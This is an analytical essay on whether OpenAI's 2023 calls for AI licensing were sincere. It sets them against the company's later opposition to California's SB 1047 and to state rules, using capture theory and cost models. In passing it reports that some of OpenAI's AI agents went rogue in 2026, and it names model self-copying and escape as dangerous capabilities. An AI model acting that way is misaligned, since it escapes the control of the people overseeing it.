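# AI companies' later opposition to binding regulation, and what it shows about their 2023 calls for licensing

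## What AI leaders asked for in 2023 and what critics suspected

In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies asked governments to regulate their industry. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known appeal when he told the US Senate that developers of the most powerful AI models should need a government licence. Critics answered that licensing would mainly protect the companies that were already ahead.

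Without OpenAI's later changes of position, the dispute might have remained guesswork about motives. In 2024 the company opposed a California safety bill. In 2025 Altman called government approval of models "disastrous", and the company asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company changed position again that September, calling for binding federal requirements after some of its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) went rogue.

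The rules in dispute concern frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

ChatGPT was about six months old when Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before and was about to tour capitals on six continents. O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, but the mood in the room was warm. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin remarks that he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

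Altman's opening statement was cautious. He said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. He went further under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and asked for an agency that could issue licences and revoke them, even if that put a company out of business. Altman agreed, saying, "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do".

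Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would enact as king or queen for a day. He wanted a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the licence. He also wanted safety standards focused on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape into the outside world, with "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". Finally, he wanted independent audits by experts who work for neither the company nor the agency.

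Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on who would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computation used to train a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and offered two examples off the cuff: the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create new biological agents. Models below the threshold would face lighter rules. He said more than once that he did not want to hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google", he told Senator Peter Welch. But he did not offer small developers a full exemption, since a smaller model could still cause great harm.

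Some of Altman's other answers help show how large the later reversal was. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do, rather than for the models of 2023. He was unsure how long that would take. When Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman began with the danger of slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", so he was already worried about competition with China when he called for licensing.

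Altman was also fairly relaxed about an industry with few firms at the top. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether concentration was dangerous, Altman saw "benefits and danger." He said fewer companies at the leading edge would be easier to watch, but consumers needed a choice. A critic could read that as a preference for keeping competitors out, though someone thinking mainly about supervision might have said the same thing.

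Altman's written request was looser than his spoken one. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", alongside testing before release, publication of the results and incentives to comply. He also raised the question of how to apply licensing globally. Registration is much milder than licensing, because a company that registers has only told the government what it is doing. Later positions therefore look like a bigger retreat when compared with the spoken testimony than with the written one.

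Later that month, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, endorsed the call for licensing and a new regulator. Google told the Commerce Department that it did not want a "Department of AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. MeriTalk reported that Google and IBM strongly opposed a single AI "super regulator".

### The capture charge

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules, or the body that enforces them, come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, raised this risk at the hearing, where he sat beside Altman and also supported a new agency. He feared a regime in which "we just keep out the little players" because only large companies can handle the burden of compliance, but he did not accuse anyone of seeking that outcome.

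Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was early to accuse AI leaders of asking for regulation to serve their companies' interests and not the public's (the capture charge). In a June 2023 essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*, he wrote that technology chief executives stood to make more money from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source developers could not easily challenge.

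Andreessen also drew a historical comparison, which Fortune (2023) described that July. Before Prohibition, Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they sincerely thought drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers wanted it banned because they expected to grow rich selling it illegally. To Andreessen, the executives asking for AI rules were the bootleggers. The comparison is cleverer than a plain accusation of lying because it recognizes that a law can have sincere supporters and still exist mostly to benefit the self-interested ones.

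Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher with a large following in the field, made the charge in more detail. He told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that requiring licences for AI was a "massively, colossally dumb idea", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He said some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Ng repeated the point to legislators in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, arguing that the rules such fear produces would "pull up the ladder" behind the companies already at the top. He granted that some people raising alarms were sincere.

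Beyond the question of motive, Ng objected to "burdensome reporting requirements" as well as licences, so in his view a rule can protect incumbents without giving the government any power to refuse a model. He also rejected a threshold based on a model's size. He argued that it makes no more sense to regulate a large electric motor than a small one, since either can end up in a dangerous medical device, and that the sensible thing is to regulate the device. If he is right, the threshold Altman proposed to spare small developers was in the wrong place.

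Econlib, a free-market economics site, published the economic version of the charge about a year after the hearing. Samuel Crombie, a start-up founder who used to work at Microsoft, and Jack Nicastro, a producer at a free-market foundation, read Altman's list of licences, safety rules and tests as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". They argued that a company can keep its profits high by improving its product or by having the government reduce the number of rivals, and that the second route is cheaper. Training a leading model already costs so much that few can try, and they argued that requiring a licence as well would make entry "virtually impossible".

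These critics all inferred OpenAI's motives from who would gain from licensing, and none produced a memo or a witness to show what the company intended. The same reasoning could be applied to Andreessen's own motives, since his firm invests in the start-ups that licensing might burden. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels that year to soften parts of the European Union's AI Act was stronger evidence for the critics' suspicion.

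Altman's promise to spare small companies answers only part of the charge. A start-up that built on other people's models, or trained modest ones, would have stayed under the threshold and needed no licence. But a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would have needed one just as it became a serious competitor, which is when a barrier would help an incumbent most. The most dangerous models would also be above the threshold, so it is hard to infer motives from the proposal.

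### Kinds of rule, from loosest to tightest

A company can support one kind of regulation while opposing another. It helps to order the kinds by how much control the developer keeps over whether and when to release a model.

When testing is voluntary, a lab lets a government body examine its model and can stop whenever it likes. In a letter to California's governor in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) pointed to an arrangement of this sort with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The two would evaluate OpenAI's models for abilities that matter for national security.

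Disclosure and incident-reporting rules are legally binding, but they only require companies to share information. A developer must publish how it manages serious risks and notify the authorities when something goes badly wrong, but no one gains the power to hold a model back. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act belong mainly in this category. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 sets deadlines that vary with the incident's severity.

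Under liability, a developer may release what it likes but must pay if a court finds it responsible for harm. Graham's example at the hearing was a ladder. If it breaks, the buyer can sue the maker, and there are known standards for building a sound one. Altman accepted that AI companies should bear "clear responsibility" but would not say whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI under existing law. SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, included liability for developers, and CSIS notes that it also placed duties on auditors and on the firms that supply computing power. Liability is the hardest kind to place in the order because it leaves the release decision to the developer, yet the prospect of an enormous judgment could frighten a company more than any compulsory test.

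Under mandatory evaluation without veto, a developer must submit a model before release for testing by the government or someone acting for it. The developer can still release the model after a bad result, but faces any consequences in publicity, politics or court. Compulsory outside audits are similar, as long as a failed audit does not by itself keep a model off the market.

Under pre-approval, a government body must clear each model before release and may refuse. The Food and Drug Administration does this for new medicines in the United States, and Marcus recommended a similar process to the senators. The developer would have to make a case that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would check it. The test could be the same as under the milder regime, but the government would decide whether the result allowed release.

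Under licensing, the most far-reaching option, a developer may not build or release certain models without a government permit, which can be withdrawn. Pre-approval applies to one finished product at a time, whereas a licence can cover a model's training as well as its release, and can apply to the company as a whole. Microsoft said a licence-holder might have to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the model for dangerous abilities, have insiders and outsiders test it extensively before release, and monitor it afterwards. Microsoft also wanted licences for data centres. It runs such centres itself, including the one in Iowa where OpenAI developed GPT-4, but it said developers should be free to build their own if they met the standards.

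Altman's 2023 list included several of these measures. The revocable permit is licensing, and the tests a model "has to pass" amount to pre-approval if the agency decides who has passed. The audits alone could count as a less strict measure. A company could therefore stop supporting licensing and pre-approval, continue to support audits and reporting, and say with some justification that it had favoured regulation throughout. A critic like Ng would not be persuaded, since he saw even the reporting rules as a way for established companies to hold back newcomers.

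### Preemption

The other recurring issue is whether the federal government or the states make the rules. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one, which is called preemption, and Congress can also preempt the states by barring them from legislating on a subject at all.

The effect of preempting state AI laws depends largely on what Congress replaces them with. A national rule may be stricter or weaker than the state laws it displaces, and if Congress puts nothing in their place, preemption is simply deregulation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a mixed version, a bipartisan bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

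At the 2023 hearing, Marcus made a version of the case for a single national rule, warning that different rules in Missouri and California could force developers to train extra versions of very expensive models. The case therefore did not begin with companies trying to escape regulation. By March 2025, OpenAI was seeking relief from state AI rules in its advice to the White House, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and Google's advice was similar.

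OpenAI later took up a different route to the same uniformity. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls it "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar AI laws and Congress can later adopt the common pattern as the national standard. The state laws stay in force until a federal one exists.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

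- 16 May 2023: Altman asks the Senate for an agency that licenses powerful AI models.
- 25 May 2023: Microsoft endorses licensing and a new regulator.
- June 2023: Google opposes a "Department of AI"; Andreessen warns of a cartel.
- October 2023: Ng attacks licensing as a way for large companies to avoid open-source competition.
- August 2024: OpenAI opposes California's SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
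- March 2025: OpenAI asks the White House for relief from state AI rules.
- 8 May 2025: Altman tells the Senate that requiring government approval of models would be "disastrous".
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 2025: OpenAI asks California to harmonise its rules with federal and international ones.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed.
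- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- 3 June 2026: OpenAI publishes a blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI.
- 4 June 2026: Members of Congress release the bill that would freeze state AI development laws and require audits.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, a safety law for frontier developers.
- August 2026: OpenAI asks California to add rules to SB 53, a move that Fortune (2026) sets against the usual assumption that companies want fewer regulations.
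- 9 September 2026: Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national rules and endorses four California bills.
- September 2026: Newsom signs two of the four, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI backs parts of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill requiring independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

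## Four readings of the 2023 appeals and what each predicts

The capture charge contains two different accusations. One is that a company wants the licence because it would keep competitors out, in which case it should welcome a real bill. The other is that it wants only the credit for asking, in which case it has reason to fight the bill.

### What counts as capture

The academic idea of regulatory capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued in the article that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its benefit. An industry with political influence could ask for money, but a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it. Control over entry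 keeps newcomers out, so Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power would seek it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938.

His better evidence came from truck weight limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Railways lost business to trucks mainly on short hauls, so if they were influencing the rules, the limits should have been tighter in states where the average rail haul was short. The limits were tighter in those states, and looser where farmers, a powerful group, owned many trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the railway. This evidence is more persuasive than showing who gained from a policy, because the rules varied with the interests that supposedly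 shaped them.

Most people who talk about capture in AI have Stigler's model in mind, in which large companies back strict rules such as licensing to block newcomers. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more widely, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public interest.

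On this definition, an industry can capture policy by making a rule too heavy or too light. Wei and colleagues' examples include high barriers to entry, rules too weak to protect the public, the absence of any rules, and poor federal policies that preempt state ones. OpenAI's later opposition to regulation could therefore count only against the claim that the company wanted a heavy rule, not against capture in general.

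Light rules may be the more common problem. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call industry pressure to weaken regulation "corrosive capture", and think it is probably now considerably more common than industry efforts to expand regulation. They link the change to the spread of health, safety and environmental rules, which left fewer agencies devoted to a single industry. (Altman's proposed AI agency would have been of the older, single-industry kind.)

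In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of tactics that can lead to capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies normally use these arguments against rules. The count is limited evidence because 75 of the articles came from one news agency, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

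Wei and colleagues also asked experts how the industry influences policy. In January and February 2024, before OpenAI opposed SB 1047, they held 17 interviews with people from government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Companies can do this by telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by announcing voluntary commitments that then become the starting point for any law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information that only the companies hold in nine. Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives came up in seven, as did the media.

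Most of these experts did not think that the industry had already captured US AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of the three doubted that this was happening. One thought AI developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for the companies to be trying to keep competitors out. The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Neither argument settles much, because the first was soon out of date and Econlib's writers drew the opposite conclusion from the same high cost of training.

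Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require more of anyone who alleges capture. The accuser should offer a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

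By this standard, the critics of 2023 could not have proved capture, because Congress never created the licensing agency Altman proposed and there was no shift in policy to explain. They alleged an attempt at capture, and evidence for that has to come from what the company did next or from documents that show what it intended.

### How a costly rule can pay

Getting a licence takes money and time. In the economic explanation, a company might want licensing anyway because the rule could hurt its rivals more.

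In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed how a dominant firm facing a fringe of small competitors can profit from a requirement that raises everyone's costs. The small firms cut their output, and some leave or never enter. With less competing supply, the dominant firm can sell the same quantity at a higher price, and it gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost. This can work even if the rivals survive, and unlike a price war, it doesn't require the dominant firm to sell at a loss until they fail. They also note that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

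The size of the gain depends on how customers respond and on which firms bear the extra cost. If many customers stop buying when the price rises, the price cannot rise much and the scheme fails. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) shows that the price rises when a rule burdens the firms supplying the last, least profitable units, or firms deciding whether to enter the market. The leader gains nothing from a rule that cuts a rival's profits without changing how much the rival produces.

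Salop and colleagues derive a test from this. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit, that motive can be ruled out. A rule that could do so is only weak evidence of the motive, because it may also protect consumers. As of 1984, they found little conclusive evidence that this kind of profit-seeking alone explained safety and environmental laws.

Some protective rules have weighed more heavily on small firms. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large companies bear the costs of drug approval far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. These effects do not show that large drug companies or banks sought the rules to burden smaller rivals.

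A case from cotton processing suggests that timing matters too. Once the large firms had paid to meet a federal standard on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now liked the rule because newcomers would have to pay the same cost. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could equally explain their silence. A former congressional staffer made a similar argument to Viscusi's when talking to Wei and colleagues about AI, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors must match them while they spend little more themselves.

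### When a licence would be worth having

For an AI company thinking only of profit, the choice comes down to a simple comparison. A licence is worth having if

*B* > *C* + *D* + *L*

where *B* is the profit the company keeps because the licence deters or slows its rivals, *C* is its own cost of compliance, *D* is the cost of releasing models later, and *L* is the cost of lost discretion, meaning that an official can now refuse, delay or attach conditions to decisions the company used to make alone.

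Stigler observed that regulation brings slow procedures and gives powerful outsiders a say in an industry's decisions. He said that both must enter into the "calculus" of whether regulation benefits the industry. In one study he cites, gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state because of the expense and delay of federal reviews.

*B* = *q* × *V*, where *V* is the profit at risk from rivals and *q* is the share of that loss the licence would prevent. The figures below are invented and meant only to suit a company of roughly OpenAI's size in each year. They all cover the same number of years ahead.

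| Illustrative figures, in millions of dollars | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at risk from rivals (*V*) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of that loss the licence prevents (*q*) | 40% | 10% |
| Profit protected (*B*) | 400 | 400 |
| Compliance (*C*) | 50 | 150 |
| Two months' delay (*D*) | 100 | 800 |
| Lost discretion (*L*) | 50 | 300 |
| Total cost (*C* + *D* + *L*) | 200 | 1,250 |
| Net gain from the licence | +200 | −850 |

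This reading predicts that a company with the same motive in both years would ask for the licence in 2023 and fight it in 2025. The biggest change is in the cost of delay, because a month without a new model costs far more once the company has a large business to lose. The licence Altman described would also have applied mainly to future models, so most of its costs were still some way off in 2023.

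The result is sensitive to *q*, though. If the licence still prevented 40 per cent of the loss in 2025, it would protect $1.6 billion of profit and leave the company $350 million better off. The company would break even at about 31 per cent. A company with growing revenue may therefore still support licensing if the licence would stop the rivals it fears.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that competition in AI gives the leading companies more reason to seek protection from the state. It reports that the lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. The argument is right about *V* but leaves out *q*. One of the institute's examples is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and an American licence would not have stopped a Chinese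 company from building it. The US government could have restricted the model's use in the United States, which might have preserved some of the leading companies' protection from competition. Stigler acknowledged that nobody can effectively control entry to some trades, such as domestic service. Leading AI companies might likewise have found a licence less useful against foreign rivals than against American start-ups.

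Delay also hurts OpenAI less if the agency holds up every serious competitor for just as long. With so many adjustable terms, a critic could explain support for licensing one year and opposition the next, and would never be proved wrong, whatever position the company took. To avoid this, the critic should say which term changed and find evidence of the change besides the company's new position.

### Four explanations for the same appeal

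The **moat reading** is that the companies wanted governments to enact licensing because it would keep competitors out. Andreessen and Ng made this charge, and it still has academic support. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, because a badly designed rule benefits a few organised firms while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else. Dickinson and the R Street Institute both cite the risk of regulatory capture as a reason for less AI-specific law. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere when the companies making them would benefit from being believed, and they include Andreessen's among their examples.

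The **strategic reading** is that the appeals were meant to win trust, shape the debate or forestall stricter rules, whether or not anyone enacted licensing. A famous precedent is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss, who quote the letter, warn against the way scholars have used it, because it shows what one interested lawyer expected of the commission rather than how the commission behaved. It is still relevant to the strategic reading because it shows that Olney thought accepting a regulator could protect an industry from something worse.

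The arithmetic of an appeal also differs from the arithmetic of a law. Let *N* be the company's net gain if licensing passes, *p* the amount by which its appeal raises the chance of that happening, and *T* the value of the trust and influence it earns by asking. Asking pays if

*T* + *pN* > 0.

Suppose licensing would leave the company $850 million worse off, but its appeal raises the chance of enactment by only five percentage points. The appeal then has an expected cost of $42.5 million, and it is worth making if it earns more than that in goodwill. So a company could rationally request a law that it doesn't want enacted. As the bill comes closer to passing, the company's support could decide the outcome, so an appeal may raise the chance of enactment by more and have a higher expected cost.

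If companies lobbied privately against regulation they supported publicly, that would be good evidence for this reading. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But their claim is about the industry and does not show what OpenAI thought in May 2023.

Under the **sincere reading**, the leaders asked for licensing because they thought powerful AI was dangerous. One of the experts interviewed in 2024 believed that some companies could be fully committed to protecting public health and safety. A person may honestly believe in a law that also makes him richer. But if licensing was profitable in 2023, companies seeking protection from competitors would have supported it too, so support for it doesn't show that a company was sincere. Support for a rule that clearly hurt the company more than it helped would be much better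 evidence.

A sincere company could still oppose a clumsy bill, but it ought to say what it would change and then support the bill if legislators make the change.

The **changed-circumstances reading** is that the leaders held the 2023 position for their stated reasons and dropped it when competition, politics or their beliefs changed. Altman might have concluded that models were less dangerous than he had feared, or that the government in office would run a licensing agency badly. Such a change is more than an excuse only if it came before the new position and bears on the reasons given for the old one. Altman had already raised competition with China when he asked for licences, so a defender of this reading who cites it would have to show that it had since become much more serious, or that Altman had learned something new about it.

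A change in OpenAI's finances is not enough to show that its 2023 call for licensing was sincere. If the company wanted licensing while that was profitable and dropped the idea when delay became expensive, its circumstances changed, but its motive was always to protect itself from competitors.

Different readings can be true of different people in one company. A think-tank leader interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that people in industry may genuinely support regulation, only for others with more selfish aims to co-opt their position, by accident or on purpose. Altman may have been sincere at the hearing while OpenAI's lobbyists worked towards something else. It is therefore safer to test predictions about the company's actions than about any one person's feelings.

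### What to expect from each

Four kinds of event can help distinguish the readings. The first column of predictions covers a case like SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, and the second covers a case like the government approval of models that Altman addressed in 2025. The third covers preemption without a federal replacement, which was at issue in the 2025 fight over state laws. The last applies whenever legislators come close to acting, as they did several times between 2024 and 2026.

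| Reading | A concrete bill that binds large developers only | A pre-approval regime | Preemption without a federal replacement | When a law looks likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moat | Supports it if the threshold catches challengers as they catch up; otherwise tries to widen it | Supports it, if the company expects to get approval more easily than its rivals | Opposes it or stays out, since it removes barriers | Pushes for passage and for terms that are hard on newcomers |
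| Strategic | Opposes it or seeks to weaken it, while still praising regulation in general | Welcomes the idea while it is remote and resists a real proposal | Supports it, since it removes rules the company hoped to avoid | Turns against the law, or backs the mildest version on offer |
| Sincere | Supports it, or asks for changes that keep the main safeguards | Supports it for the most dangerous models, even at a cost | Opposes it, since it leaves the danger unregulated | Keeps supporting the law and spends political capital on it |
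| Changed circumstances | Supports it until the relevant change, then may oppose it for that reason | Supports it before the change and explains any later opposition | Opposes it at first; may support it if the change makes state rules seem harmful | Shifts with outside events, and not with the bill's chances |

The column on preemption separates the readings best. A company that wants barriers to competition should be reluctant to remove state laws, and a company that fears the technology should be even more reluctant. Only the strategic reading predicts support for preemption from the start. A company that wants to keep out competitors even has a reason to like a patchwork of state laws, because it can afford a compliance team for fifty states and a start-up cannot. If it campaigns for preemption anyway, it probably values its own freedom from regulation more than the burden on its rivals.

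A bill limited to large developers is harder to interpret. It exempts most start-ups, so it offers a smaller moat than a licence required of everyone. Like Altman's threshold, however, it may catch a challenger just as that challenger starts to threaten the leader. A company seeking a moat might support such a bill, or complain that it exempts too many developers, but would have little reason to complain that it hurts small firms it doesn't cover.

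The last column is the most useful for telling strategy from a change of circumstances. If OpenAI's support fades each time a bill gains votes and returns once the bill is unlikely to become law, the strategic reading fits well. If its support falls after some outside event, including in places where no bill is close to passing, a change of circumstances is more likely. But the two are hard to separate because outside events also affect a bill's chances. A new administration hostile to regulation might change a company's view of what is wise and, at the same time, make asking for rules less popular.

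When a bill is about to pass, a company can also support it because opposition would be futile. Support at that stage is weak evidence of sincerity, especially if the company spent the previous months weakening the text.

### What would count as a reversal

OpenAI did not promise in 2023 to support every AI law. Its later opposition to a rule counts as a reversal only if the rule was no stricter than the one it had requested, the rule came from a comparable level of government, and the company's reasons for opposing it applied equally in 2023.

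Strictness depends on the provision. Altman's 2023 list included independent audits, so OpenAI would meet this part of the test if it later opposed compulsory audits as such. OpenAI would not meet it by opposing a bill over a new kind of liability for harm, even if the bill also required audits. It also matters whether the comparison is with his spoken request or the milder written one.

The level of government matters because Altman asked for a federal agency. A company can want one national licence and honestly object to fifty state ones. But this defence works only if the objection is about who makes the rule. If OpenAI said that outside testing was too slow or that officials could not judge a model, the complaint would apply equally to a federal licence.

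Competition with China and conflicting state laws, two reasons companies later gave for opposing binding regulation, had already come up at the 2023 hearing. Either could still justify a new position if the facts had changed enough, for example if a foreign developer had unexpectedly caught up with the American leaders. A company would need to identify the change and explain why it now outweighed the danger that had justified licensing.

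This test is generous to companies, because every bill has flaws and a competent lobbyist can find a new one each time. A company might oppose ten bills in a row without clearly reversing its position. One way to catch this is to check whether the company names a version of the rule that it would accept and then supports that version when a legislator introduces it. If it does, its objections were probably to the details.

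## OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024

Fifteen months after Altman asked the US Senate for licensing, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill for the most powerful AI models that was close to passing. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the state Senate the next day, by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office. Wiener called it a "light touch" measure. Start-ups, venture capitalists and many large technology companies considered it an overreach for a technology still in its infancy, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

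### What the bill required, and of whom

Most AI developers would have had no duties under the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models whose training both used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further to change what it does, would also have had a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

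If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, and a company that fine-tunes a model reaches its threshold only after spending $30 million. If the price of computing halved, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations before spending $100 million, so the law would cover fewer models of a given size. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds each year, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation. It therefore could not have extended the law to a start-up training its own model from scratch for $20 million.

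Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed, and show the attorney general the full text on request.

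The bill's definition of critical harm covered disasters such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

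Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a failure of its controls, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

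The bill would have let employees report dangers to the attorney general or the state labour commissioner, and barred companies from stopping them or retaliating. The protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

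The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek a court order and damages, including punitive damages.

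Under SB 1047, developers could train and release a model without official approval. The developer chose the tests, judged the results, and had up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. A court could order the company to withdraw the model, but only after the attorney general brought a case. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve new thresholds, audit rules and guidance but could not clear or reject individual models.

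### How the bill compared with Altman's proposal

SB 1047 combined disclosure, liability and compulsory audits. This made it stricter than voluntary testing but less strict than the licensing Altman had called for in 2023, because it did not require pre-approval.

| Subject | Altman's spoken proposal, May 2023 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build or release | A licence that an agency could withdraw | None needed |
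| Tests before release | Specific tests that a model must pass | Tests that the developer chose and judged |
| Outside checks | Audits by independent experts | A yearly independent audit |
| Threshold | Computing power, or preferably capabilities | Computing power and cost |
| Public body | A new agency that grants licences | A state board that approves regulations |
| Consequence of a breach | Loss of the licence | Penalties, damages or a court order |

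The bill went further than Altman's proposal in some ways. He had not proposed whistleblower protections or duties for computing clusters, and he had been vague about liability. The bill's fixed penalties would have been modest for a company of OpenAI's size, but damages after a real catastrophe could have been enormous, so a company that feared juries more than regulators could have preferred his proposal. But he had also wanted an agency that could revoke a company's licence, which makes it hard to see SB 1047 as the more burdensome of the two.

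### Kwon's letter

OpenAI (2024) set out its opposition in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted and after months of discussion with his staff. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. He supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but asked for the whole subject to be left to the federal government.

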